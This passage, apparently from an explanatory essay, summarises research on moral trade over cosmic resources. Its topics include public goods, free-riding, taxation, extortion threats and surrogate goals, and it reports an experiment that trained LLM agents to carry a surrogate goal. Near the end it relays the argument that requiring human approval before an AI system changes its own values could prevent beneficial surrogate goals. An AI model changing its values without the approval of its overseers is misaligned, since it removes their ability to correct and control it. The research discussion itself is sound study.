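| $10,000 | Already has $400 | $5,200 | $4,800 |

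Someone who is already comfortable can hold out for more of *y* than someone with no comforts, who has a lot to lose if the talks fail.

The last two rows show that delay matters much less when there is more to divide. The person settles for comfort alone only if comfort is worth at least as much to them as spending the rest on *y*. At $1,200 the two are equal, since comfort and $800 of *y* are each worth 20 points. At $10,000, the leftover $9,600 is worth 240 points, and the person bargains almost like a linear party from the start. An early agreement about cosmic resources would therefore save the linear side a lot only if other people's linear wants were extremely weak, as with the person who gets 99% of their achievable value from their first galaxy.

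Forethought gives another reason to bargain early. People don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they might agree now to follow some widely endorsed way of reflecting. Once they had reflected and knew what they valued, those who stood to lose from that agreement would be less willing to accept it.

### Would linear values become common?

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise between humans and digital minds assumes that selfish wants are satisfied almost at once as wealth grows. The surveys offer some support for this, at least for comforts people can imagine today. But Forethought argues that linear values, though rare now, may spread. It gives two reasons: wealth will shift people's attention to the wants that take the most to satisfy, and reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to linear moral views.

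These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how much value people get from their resources and the other is about how they would spend them. As the 1.01 formula showed, a person can spend nearly everything on a linear want that adds very little value. The remaining disagreement is over how strong linear wants would be compared with the desire for comfort, which neither the surveys nor the data on giving measure.

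Forethought doesn't claim to know how common such wants would be, but its rough guess about the altruistic share of linear preferences implies that about one person in ten would have approximately linear preferences of some kind. The later paper on moral public goods considers linear preferences plausible but is "massively uncertain" about what people will want in the long run.

Reflection may also change people less than this suggests. Forethought itself doubts that most people would act on the conclusions of their more thoughtful selves. Even if you suspected that, after countless years of moral reflection, you would no longer see any reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. People who feel this way about family and home could keep satiable values even if the arguments for linear values were good.

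Perhaps most people have no definite curve to discover through reflection. Forethought thinks it likely that many people's judgments about which futures are better don't fit any precise scale of value. If so, it would be hard to say what share of the achievable value a division had given them.

If humans, aliens and AI systems would tend to converge on the same morality after reflection, MacAskill thinks he would probably come to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale. Otherwise, he expects his values to stay closer to common sense.

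## What holders of linear values can gain from each other

When two parties with linear values split the galaxies evenly, each gets half of what it hoped for. To do better, they need to find galaxies that suit one side more than the other, or uses of a galaxy that serve both sides.

Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. This can be true even if the best use of a galaxy on one view is nearly worthless on the other. For example, hedonists care only about bliss, while other people care mainly about wisdom. Neither group sees value in a galaxy of minds that have only what the other group wants, but they could agree to fill both galaxies with minds that are blissful and wise. Such minds are a hybrid good, meaning one thing that scores highly on two or more values.

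The gain from building hybrids depends on how good they are by each side's values. Suppose each side owns one galaxy, and a hybrid galaxy gives each side a fraction *h* of the value it would get from a galaxy used only for its own values. If each side uses its galaxy only for its own values, each gets 1. If both build hybrids, each gets 2*h*, so they gain if *h* is more than a half. A hybrid that is 90% as good on both views gives each side 1.8. No deal of any kind can more than double what each side gets, because a linear party that owns half of everything already has half of the most it could ever get.

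With *n* equal parties, each can end up with at most *n* times the value it started with. A hybrid good that scores a fraction *h* of the optimum on every party's values multiplies each party's value by *nh*. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred parties would need one good that was nearly optimal by all their values, and Forethought doubts that such a good would exist in most cases. But a good that scored only 10% on each of a hundred values would still give everyone ten times what they had.

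Even for two parties, *h* may not be more than a half. If a mind can only divide its energy between feeling blissful and thinking wisely, an even division gives *h* = 0.5, and the parties gain nothing. They gain if some of what the mind does serves both values. For example, if the possible scores for bliss and wisdom lie on a quarter circle, so that their squares add up to 1, the balanced design scores 0.71 on each, and both sides gain 41%. Forethought expects no such gain when each side's best use of resources is very particular. If the hedonists' ideal is a tiny mind that repeats one perfect moment, giving it enough memory and thought to be wise might use up most of the energy that was producing bliss.

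Smaller adjustments might still be worth making. In another of Forethought's examples, one person wants pleasure and the other wants freedom. Suppose each can give up 1% of their own value to produce 10% as much of the other's value as a galaxy devoted to it would. If both do this, each ends up with 1.09 instead of 1.

A small party could gain proportionally much more from hybrids than a large one. If it owns 1% of the galaxies, its partner can gain at most about 1% from any deal, so the partner won't give up much. But if *h* is 0.9, the partner loses only a tenth of a galaxy's value for each of its galaxies that becomes a hybrid. The small party can turn all its own galaxies into hybrids to compensate the partner for doing the same with another 9% of the galaxies. At best, the small party then gets 9% of its achievable value instead of 1%.

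People with similar values can gain less from trading with each other than with someone whose values differ more. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Forethought expects Claudia to gain more from trading with either worshipper than they can gain from each other. A shrine in an untouched forest might please both Annie and Claudia, but Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once.

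### Differences over place, time and risk

Holders of linear values can gain from trade without a hybrid if they want different places, as in *Stratified Utopia*. For example, one might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.

The parties can also differ in how long they are willing to wait. Imagine that settlers can reach 1% of the galaxies soon and the rest much later, and that two parties each start with half of the early galaxies and half of the late ones. One is so impatient that it cares almost entirely about the early galaxies, and the other doesn't mind waiting. If the impatient party takes all the early galaxies and the patient party takes all the late ones, the patient party goes from 50% of its achievable value to 99%, and the impatient party from 50% to nearly 100%.

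Holders of linear values have less to gain from trading risk with each other. People whose values have diminishing returns can sell risky claims to linear buyers, but two linear parties who maximise expected value have no reason to swap a guaranteed galaxy for a gamble of equal expected value. They could still trade if they disagreed about the odds, but Forethought expects superintelligent advice to make such disagreements rarer.

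If both parties have linear values and care equally about every place and time, they can gain from trade only through hybrids. Forethought considers large mutual gains especially unlikely in this case. Without them, each party's share of its achievable value would be about the same as its starting share of resources.

### Moral public goods

The trades described so far give each side more of what it wants most. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) looks at what people might gain from something they all want a little.

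In its opening example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with "consensium", a made-up name for whatever best satisfies the values they all share, such as flourishing civilizations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own self-sims a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium and doesn't care about anyone else's self-sims. If they all make self-sims, each gets the equivalent of 1,000 galaxies of consensium. If they all make consensium, each gets a million galaxies, which is a thousand times better.

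In the formula above, consensium is a hybrid with an *h* of only 0.001, but a million people share it, so *nh* is 1,000. Each person still gets only 0.1% of the value they would get if every galaxy held their own self-sims, so people who count their selfish wants as part of what makes a future good would still be far from a near-best future. Someone who judges the future only by the shared values would see a much better result, because all the resources now serve those values.

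Forethought takes the term "moral public good" from Christiano, who uses it for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. His example is a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles receive about 90% of all income. Each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about the welfare of all the peasants combined, and welfare is logarithmic in income.

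A peasant benefits 10,000 times as much from a dollar as a noble does. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving a dollar away is worth only a hundredth as much to them as keeping it. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble raises $1,000 for the peasants, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar they lose. Nobles who would never give anything away should therefore vote for the tax.

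The nobles should keep raising the tax until the two groups have equal total incomes. If all of the tax goes to the peasants, this happens at 45%, when a noble has 5,500 times a peasant's original income and a peasant has 5.5 times. Christiano says the nobles would prefer even a 90% tax, paid out equally to everyone, to no tax at all. They would, but only just, because a tax that high uses up almost all of their gain. He thinks the argument supports taking something like half of high incomes, rather than 99%.

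Because there are a thousand nobles, supporting the tax takes far less altruism than giving alone. A noble would give alone only if they cared about each peasant at least one ten-thousandth as much as about themselves, but would support the tax if they cared one ten-millionth as much. Forethought notes that Milton Friedman made the underlying point in 1962, when he wrote that people might be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but not without that assurance. Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who held that private donors could feed the hungry as well as the state could.

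One reader doubted that people treat poverty relief this way, because governments would then have made binding agreements on foreign aid, as they have on other global problems. Christiano pointed to the target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. The reader replied that nothing enforces the target and that donor countries' aid had fallen as a share of their income since 1960. Christiano thought this was weak evidence because countries rarely coordinate well on anything, though he agreed that Americans don't want to spend much on aid.

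### A model with ten billion people

Forethought's main model is the formula from the previous section with a third term for consensium. A person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on basic comforts, *y* is what they spend on self-sims, and *g* is what the whole society spends on consensium. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

If one person controls all the money, an extra dollar of self-sims always adds 0.025 and an extra dollar of consensium always adds 5 × 10⁻¹², so this person never buys consensium. As before, they spend $400 on comfort and the rest on self-sims, because beyond that point an extra dollar of comfort adds less than 0.025.

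If everyone has an equal share but decides alone, each person has $10,000 and makes the same comparison. Each spends $400 on comfort and $9,600 on self-sims, so the whole population spends $4 trillion on comfort and $96 trillion on self-sims.

If people coordinate by agreeing to match each other's gifts to consensium, each dollar a person gives comes with a dollar from everyone else, $10 billion in all. This adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims, so nobody buys self-sims. Each person buys comfort only until an extra dollar of it adds 0.05, which happens at $100, and gives the remaining $9,900 to consensium.

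| Who decides | Comfort | Self-sims | Consensium | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion for that person |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 each |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 each |

Coordination moves 99% of the money to consensium but only about doubles each person's utility, because consensium is only slightly better than self-sims even at a discount of 99.99999999%.

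The agreement is worth making only if more than five billion people join, because in this model each person values self-sims five billion times as much as consensium. If 4.9 billion joined, a dollar from each would add only 0.0245 to each person's utility, and all of them would do better to keep buying self-sims. Nobody knows what the real ratio would be. Forethought finds a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible, and tentatively concludes that power should be widely spread, as long as people can coordinate.

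People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group on something closer to their own values. Take a nationalist who values self-sims at 1 per unit of resources, benefits to their nation at 0.01 and consensium at 0.0001. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people are fellow nationalists, one unit from each of them is worth 10 million to the nationalist, while one unit of consensium from everyone is worth only 1 million. The nationalist should join the smaller group. In general, people compare groups by multiplying each group's size by how much they value what it would fund.

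A project that a large group agrees on may also be worth little to outsiders. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and vast nature preserves as shared projects that might be worse than letting people spend the money on themselves. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, since most people's values aren't directly opposed.

### Free-riding

The coordinated outcome is hard to reach because each person would rather let the others pay. Someone who keeps their $10,000 while everyone else contributes gets 260 from their own spending and 495 from the consensium, for a total of 755, compared with 505 if they contribute. A person who gives $9,900 while nobody else does gets only 10. So each person does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do, and if everyone keeps it, each ends up with 260.

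People have sometimes avoided this problem by excluding those who don't pay. Forethought's example is lighthouses, which may have been funded partly by harbour fees. But exclusion can't work when the benefit is being glad that a distant civilization is flourishing, because nobody can stop a person who hasn't paid from being glad.

Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent AI would solve the problem by making contracts reliable and easy to make. An obvious candidate is the assurance contract, which commits its signers to pay only if enough people sign. If the contract requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, because the deal collapses if anyone refuses to sign. But a contract that needed 10 billion signatures would fail if one person was stubborn or confused, or if its designer had misjudged what one person wanted.

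Requiring only 90% of the signatures avoids this fragility but makes free-riding possible again. In Forethought's example, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on their own self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and $900 goes to consensium, with anything above that wasted in the model. The $900 is worth $9 to each person, so signers gain a net $8 and non-signers gain $9.

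A signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. In that case it gains the signer $8, while if 900 or more others sign, it costs them $1 for nothing. People are therefore indifferent between signing and not signing when

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign).

This holds if each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%. Any one signature then has less than a 4% chance of deciding the outcome, and the contract goes through only about a third of the time.

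Larger populations have more to gain, but each signature is less likely to matter. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% of self-sims, Forethought calculates that a contract passes 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract would still give each of them $900 of value for $1, but it would almost never pass. Forethought puts the chance at 0.001%, though its equation seems to give about 0.1%. In the model with 10 billion people, a 90% contract would give signers only $1.80 of value for each dollar, so it would have practically no chance of passing.

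These figures assume that everyone signs with the same probability. The 1,000 people could do better if exactly 900 signed. None of the 900 would want to withdraw, because the deal would then fail, and none of the other 100 would want to join. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that when a public good is all or nothing, efficient equilibria like this exist, and no group could make all its members better off by changing their choices together. Choosing the 900 is hard, because everyone would rather be one of the other 100. A designer could draw 900 names and offer the contract only to them, but it would then need all 900 signatures, so a single refusal would again end the deal.

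A "dominant" assurance contract also pays signers a small sum if too few people sign. This reduces free-riding less than it seems to, because free-riders hope the contract will succeed without them, and signers get the payment only if it fails. Another proposal, quadratic funding, attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the matching money.

A unanimous contract might work if people were perfectly rational and everyone could see their preferences. The contract's designer could invite exactly those who stood to gain, and they would all sign. But advanced technology might let people change their own values. Someone who expected such an offer could stop themselves caring about consensium, so that the designer would leave them out. By their original values, they would lose almost nothing, because everyone else would still pay for the consensium and they could keep their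 money for self-sims. Everyone has this incentive, so they might all do it, leaving nobody to pay.

The designer could respond by promising in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good. A person who stopped caring would then ruin the deal by refusing to sign, so they would have no reason to stop. But they could try to change their values before the designer made the promise. Forethought suspects this race to commit first may have no solution.

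### An impossibility result and the case for taxes

Economists have long known how to design rules that lead self-interested people to fund the right amount of a public good if everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, asked what happens if people can first decide whether to take part.

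In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of money. The first gets *x* + 2 ln *y* and the second gets *x* + 3 ln *y*, where *x* is the money a person keeps and *y* is the total spent on the public good. Under the standard rules, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, so *y* is 5 and the first gets 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.22. If the first stays out, they keep all 3 units and the second still spends 3, so the first gets 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.20. The second also does better by staying out, with 6.08 instead of 5.83.

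Larger groups make this worse. With utility functions of this kind and at least two people of each type, each person prefers to stay out if everyone else takes part. Saijo and Yamato also prove more generally that, for some preferences, at least one person will want to stay out of any scheme whose rules always have a feasible equilibrium and never make existing members contribute more in total when someone joins.

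Full participation can therefore break down, but some people may still contribute. In the example with two people, the second person still spends 3 on the public good after the first drops out. The outlook is worse in Forethought's model, where a lone contributor achieves practically nothing by their own standards.

The theorems also assume that people know each other's preferences and that anyone can produce the good. If only the designer could produce it, the designer could refuse until everyone joined, but the designer would need the power to stop everyone else from producing it. In experiments that Saijo and Yamato cite, cooperation emerged anyway, partly because people were willing to punish others out of spite. The theorems don't cover every mechanism with repeated rounds, and Forethought hopes that one might work if people can see who paid in earlier rounds.

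People may also contribute because of social pressure, to win praise or avoid disapproval, but Forethought expects this to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Norms are hard to renegotiate if they demand the wrong amount or punish people too harshly.

For now, Forethought thinks taxation is the best approach. A government can make everyone pay for the shared goods that people vote for, so nobody can gain by holding out. This is one reason Forethought gives for keeping one government or a few after advanced AI arrives, rather than letting people do whatever they like with their own galaxies or dividing space among millions of independent states. Such a government could also deal with dangers that threaten whole galaxies.

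Taxes can hurt people who don't share the consensus. In the model with 10 billion people, everyone who values consensium gains from a $9,900 tax. But someone who places no value on it falls from 260 to 10, because they have only $100 left for comfort. Forethought accepts that taxes make some people pay for goods they don't care about, while the goods a minority prefers may get no funding. This is a serious drawback, because a voluntary moral trade leaves no participant worse off.

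The possibility of taxation could also make voluntary agreement easier. Economic models usually assume that anyone who rejects a scheme can stop the public good from being provided. In *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, Grüner instead assumes that if someone rejects the scheme, people will hold a majority vote and split the cost equally. There may then be efficient schemes that everyone would accept, at least for goods that can't be provided in part. People have less reason to refuse when the majority may make them pay anyway.

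### If people have other kinds of preferences

The benefits of coordination depend on people responding to the lower price of consensium, and some might not. The people in the previous section who give a fixed fraction of their money will give the same fraction even when each dollar brings in another $10 billion. If this is because their selfish and altruistic sides bargain over the budget, the altruistic side values only their own giving, not how much everyone gives. They then don't treat consensium as a public good, so they gain nothing from coordinating.

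Coordination helps if both kinds of goods have diminishing returns that follow a power curve. For example, each person's utility might be √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is spending on idiosyncratic goods (things that only they value) and *g* is total spending on the shared good. A single ruler with this utility function would spend about 1% of all resources on the shared good. A hundred people acting alone would spend only about 0.01%, because each would have less money and would want to spend a larger share of it on themselves. If the hundred coordinated, they would spend 50%.

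A single ruler can spend more on the shared good than a group would if selfish wants have a threshold. In Forethought's example, each person values min(1, *x*) + *kg*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *g* is the total spent on the shared good, and *k* is between 0 and 1. With 1,000 units of resources, a ruler spends one unit on themselves and 999 on the shared good. Suppose instead that a hundred people coordinate. If *k* is 0.005 and each gives up one unit of their own spending, the extra 100 units for the shared good are worth 0.5 to each person, less than the 1 each gives up. They therefore satisfy their own wants first and spend the remaining 900 on the shared good. If *k* is 0.02, the extra 100 units are worth 2 to each person, so they spend all 1,000 on the shared good.

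This exception matters more when the threshold is higher. If each person wants one star, a crowd of 10 billion would give almost as much to the shared good as a single ruler would, but if each wants a galaxy, the crowd could use up half of everything within reach before giving anything.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

A more speculative proposal would remove free-riding without contracts or taxes. If two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating, one copy's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too, so both have a reason to cooperate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies this idea to a universe so large that it contains many beings who think like us but have different values. We can't affect them, but our choices may be evidence of what they will choose. Someone who buys consensium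 then learns that similar beings are probably buying it too, rather than buying self-sims, which are worthless to everyone but the buyer and any exact copies. Forethought calculates the benefit by dividing the number of correlated beings who share a person's consensus values by the number who share their idiosyncratic ones. It thinks each dollar might correspond to more than $10³⁰ of consensium elsewhere. Since this doesn't depend on how many people share power on Earth, even a dictator could have a reason to take part.

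The argument fails if there are too few such beings, or if a person's choice is little evidence of theirs. It also depends on a decision theory that treats evidence about distant choices as a reason to act, which many causal decision theorists would reject because nothing we do can change those choices. Researchers at Forethought disagree about how often beings who reason alike would have different idiosyncratic values. In Treutlein's model, a person who thinks nearly everyone shares their values has little to gain. With square root returns, as the probability that another being has different values falls, the gains fall roughly with the square of that probability. Beings who can't communicate also have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as one they might all think of, but it is unclear what the default point would be when nobody is negotiating.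 Some of them might also do better by cooperating only among themselves.

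## Threats that could undo the gains

Free-riding can stop people from making a good deal, but threats can leave them worse off than if nobody could make deals. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice can bind herself to a promise, she can also bind herself to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

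One way to tell threats from offers is to count a proposal as a threat if it leaves the other party worse off than if the proposer had never existed. If Alice offers to build an animal sanctuary for a fee, Bob can turn her down and lose nothing, so her proposal is an offer.

The test gives an odd result in some cases. Suppose Alice runs a factory farm because she likes cheap meat, and Bob pays her to close it. Bob is worse off than if she had never existed, but she isn't extorting him, because she would have run the farm whether or not he cared. In Forethought's example, by contrast, she mistreats the animals only because he cares. Bob may find it hard to tell which motive Alice has, just as Kaufman's neighbour couldn't tell whether the homeowner really wanted a second storey.

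A threat works by moving the default point. Suppose Alice and Bob both have linear values and get nothing if their talks fail. The Nash solution gives each of them half the galaxies. Now suppose Alice commits to causing harm if the talks fail. Bob considers this harm as bad as 40% of the galaxies would be good, and causing it would leave Alice worse off by the equivalent of 10% of the galaxies. The Nash solution then gives her 65% and Bob 35%. Bob has lost 30% of his share, even though Alice never carried out the threat. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

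Someone with satiable values is much safer from this kind of loss. If Bob wanted only one of 10 billion galaxies, Alice would gain almost nothing by taking it, so the Nash solution would still give it to him unless the threatened harm was roughly 10 billion times as bad for him as losing the galaxy. But he would suffer if the talks failed and she carried out her threat.

### When someone carries out a threat

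An executed threat is harm someone inflicts because the other party didn't give in. Neither side wants this outcome, but binding commitments can produce it. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they learn that the demands are incompatible. In the same way, Alice might bind herself to punish a refusal while Bob is binding himself to refuse.

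Even a few threats that are carried out could outweigh large gains from trade. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each unit is worth 1 point if spent on good things and −100 if spent on carrying out threats. If 1% goes to carrying out threats, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than nothing. If 0.5% does, the total is 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, just short of a mostly great future. But if a unit spent on carrying out threats were worth only −1, spending 1% that way would still leave 98 points.

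The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but harm could outweigh good for several reasons. On some moral views, suffering matters more than happiness, and on others, goodness has an upper limit but badness doesn't. It may also take fewer resources to create something terrible than something equally good. Threats make this imbalance more likely, because a threatener has reason to look for whatever the victim would hate most for a given amount of resources. MacAskill notes that Alice could instead threaten to destroy or withhold something Bob values, but he finds this less worrying because doing specific harm generally seems more effective.

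### Adding up goods and bads

If value has an upper limit, the damage also depends on how goods and bads combine. Under joint aggregation, one subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the limit to the result. Under separate aggregation, one totals the goods and the bads, applies any limit to each total, and then compares the two.

For example, suppose goodness has a limit of 1 point, which one flourishing galaxy is enough to reach. Suppose also that 1% of 10 billion galaxies contain harm, and that each of these is as bad as each of the others is good. Under joint aggregation, the good galaxies outnumber the bad by 9.8 billion, so the future is still worth the full 1 point. Under separate aggregation, the 9.9 billion good galaxies are together worth only 1 point. If badness also has a limit of 1 point, the 100 million bad galaxies bring the total to 0. If badness has no limit, the total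 is about −100 million.

On this last view, later goods can't fully make up for earlier bads. MacAskill points out that an atrocity would therefore lower the value of the best future we could still achieve, though he doubts this matters much in practice.

Forethought uses these distinctions to judge under which moral views the future could still be mostly great. The middle column of the table covers the case where carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

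| If the correct moral view has... | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit, joint aggregation, and bads that don't weigh much more than goods | Mostly great future likely | Mostly great future likely |
| An upper limit, joint aggregation, and bads that weigh heavily | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| An upper limit, separate aggregation, and a lower limit at least as large | Unlikely; value probably zero at most | Much more hopeful |
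| An upper limit, separate aggregation, and no lower limit or a far larger one | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing | Much more hopeful |
| No upper limit, and bads that don't weigh heavily | Uncertain; plausible if the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Trade alone probably not enough |
| No upper limit, and bads that weigh heavily | Unlikely | Trade alone probably not enough |

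The right-hand column seems too generous to views with separate aggregation. In the example above, a single galaxy full of suffering would cancel all the good in the universe, whatever caused the suffering. Preventing threats would not be enough if the linear side's most productive method caused misery as a by-product. On these views, people would need to prevent nearly all large-scale harm, and executed threats are only one source of it.

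Because so many views are sensitive to executed threats, Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent them, even at considerable cost.

### How common threats might be

Baumann (2019) notes in *Surrogate goals and private information* that carrying out a threat uses up resources and can damage the threatener's reputation or provoke other parties. Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by mistreating the animals unless she wants to be believed next time. If Bob foresees this, he will refuse, and if Alice foresees his refusal, she won't threaten him. Very capable parties should be good at this kind of reasoning. Tomasik cites a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to war.

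But a binding commitment removes Alice's chance to reconsider, and Bob has to be very likely to refuse before her threats stop being worth making. Suppose Alice demands 10 galaxies and would lose one by carrying out the threat. If Bob has a 10% chance of giving in, she expects to gain 1 galaxy and lose 0.9, so the threat is just worth making, and nine times out of ten she will have to carry it out. Only if his chance of giving in is below one in eleven does she expect a net loss. If she would lose 10 galaxies by carrying it out, she would need at least an even chance of success. Larger losses for the threatener therefore make threats rarer, but a party that is merely reluctant to give in may face more executed threats than one that always gives in.

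Little public research shows which of these considerations would outweigh the others. Forethought explains that people are reluctant to share their findings because just learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject much, despite its importance, and they don't estimate how often people would carry out threats.

### Laws and refusal

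The most familiar remedy is to ban extortion. Threats destroy value overall, so most parties should expect to gain from a ban. But Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. A party that is good at making threats might want compensation for giving them up, and could threaten to stay outside the law until it got some. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is hard in cases like Alice's farm.

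Distance makes enforcement harder. Tomasik points out that whoever controls a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors sent there, and might then be able to hide what they had done. He suggests keeping a balance of factions in every galaxy so that they can restrain each other. Dividing space would then lose much of its appeal, since the utilitarians and the common-sense majority would have to live side by side everywhere. One faction might also wipe out the others in its galaxy before anyone elsewhere could respond.

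A potential victim can instead commit never to give in. If everyone knows about the commitment in time, threatening that person is pointless. But the threatener may not believe the commitment, or may have already committed to the threat, expecting the victim to give in. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2018) adds that a policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, so they may punish people who adopt one to discourage others. They would aim that punishment at whatever the victim really cares about.

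### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposes making threats harmless even when they are carried out. Suppose a person who fears death threats could change what they care about. They might add a surrogate goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and care about it as strongly as they care about staying alive. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill them. If the victim refused and the extortionist carried out the threat, the only result would be a useless piece of platinum. Surrogate goals are more realistic for AI systems than for people, who can't easily choose what to care about.

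Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, because the victim may still give in and lose resources. They also work only if the threatener believes the new goal is real and finds it about as attractive a target as the old one. If platinum becomes scarce, for example, killing may again be the cheaper threat. The threatener may also know things about these costs that the victim doesn't, or may threaten both goals at once to raise the pressure. A victim who has adopted one surrogate goal would also have a reason to protect it with another, or to drop it, unless they could commit to keeping it.

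Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money, so that the models would give in to threats to burn money as often as to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to draft scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, which left 101. Each scenario has an ordinary threat and an equally large surrogate threat. In one, a company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant.

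Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training on example responses worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

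These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could only give in or refuse. Some tended to refuse every threat, so the researchers had to adjust the models' instructions to get more varied behaviour. The models never faced an extortionist who could choose between the two kinds of threat, so the experiment shows that a model can treat both alike, but not that a real extortionist would choose the harmless one.

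### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In another example, from DiGiovanni, two sides agree to simulate a war if their talks fail and accept the simulated result instead of fighting a real one. They don't have to agree on what division would be fair, and in principle neither side gains or loses bargaining power.

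*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments can help, using a version of the game of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each scores −9. If only one dares, that player scores 5 and the other scores 1. If both swerve, each scores 3. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for them, but conceding produces the largest total.

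The players can agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and let their answers determine what they really do. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays them 3, so they score 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of the crash and otherwise makes both swerve, for an average of −2 each. The agreement halves every original score and then adds 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to choose "dare" or "swerve" as before. On average, neither is worse off than without the agreement, whatever they would have done.

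Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such schemes on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which one to use. Random games can't show how often real conflicts would allow a safe Pareto improvement.

Even if a suitable scheme exists, each party has to want to join it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) reports that parties that can see enough of each other's decision-making have their own reasons to avoid catastrophic failures. If they all adopt certain strategies, each gets at least as much as in the trade it likes least. But DiGiovanni explains that this result assumes the parties commit independently and can verify what the others would have done in other circumstances. Otherwise, a party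 might demand more because it expects failed talks to do less harm, and the others might then refuse to take part.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that early decisions could prevent them from doing so. For example, developers might take the sensible-sounding precaution of forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

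## Whether a dominant controller would keep the agreement

Threats matter while each party can still hurt the other. If one party wins outright and becomes the controller, it no longer needs to threaten or bargain with anyone, and its earlier agreements will last only if it chooses to keep them. Reaching an agreement should be easier than keeping one, because most parties have good reason to want a deal while they might still lose.

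### Before anyone has won

If two equally strong parties compete for 10 billion galaxies and the winner takes them all, each can expect 50% of the value it could achieve. If one party wants only one galaxy and the other has linear values, they could instead split the galaxies so that the first gets one and the second gets the rest, which would give each nearly 100%.

Two linear parties have much less reason to settle. Each values half the galaxies for certain the same as an even chance of getting all of them, so a split saves only what the fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy 10% of the galaxies, fighting is worth 45% of them to each side, compared with 50% for an even split.

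Rival factions can do better if they want different things from space. Tomasik describes a race between a faction that wants to fill space with flourishing minds and one that wants to fill it with paperclips. If both are risk-neutral, each can treat its chance of winning as equivalent to owning that fraction of the cosmos. The paperclip faction needs planets with iron and carbon, while the other mostly needs starlight to power its simulations, so each can trade away what it needs less.

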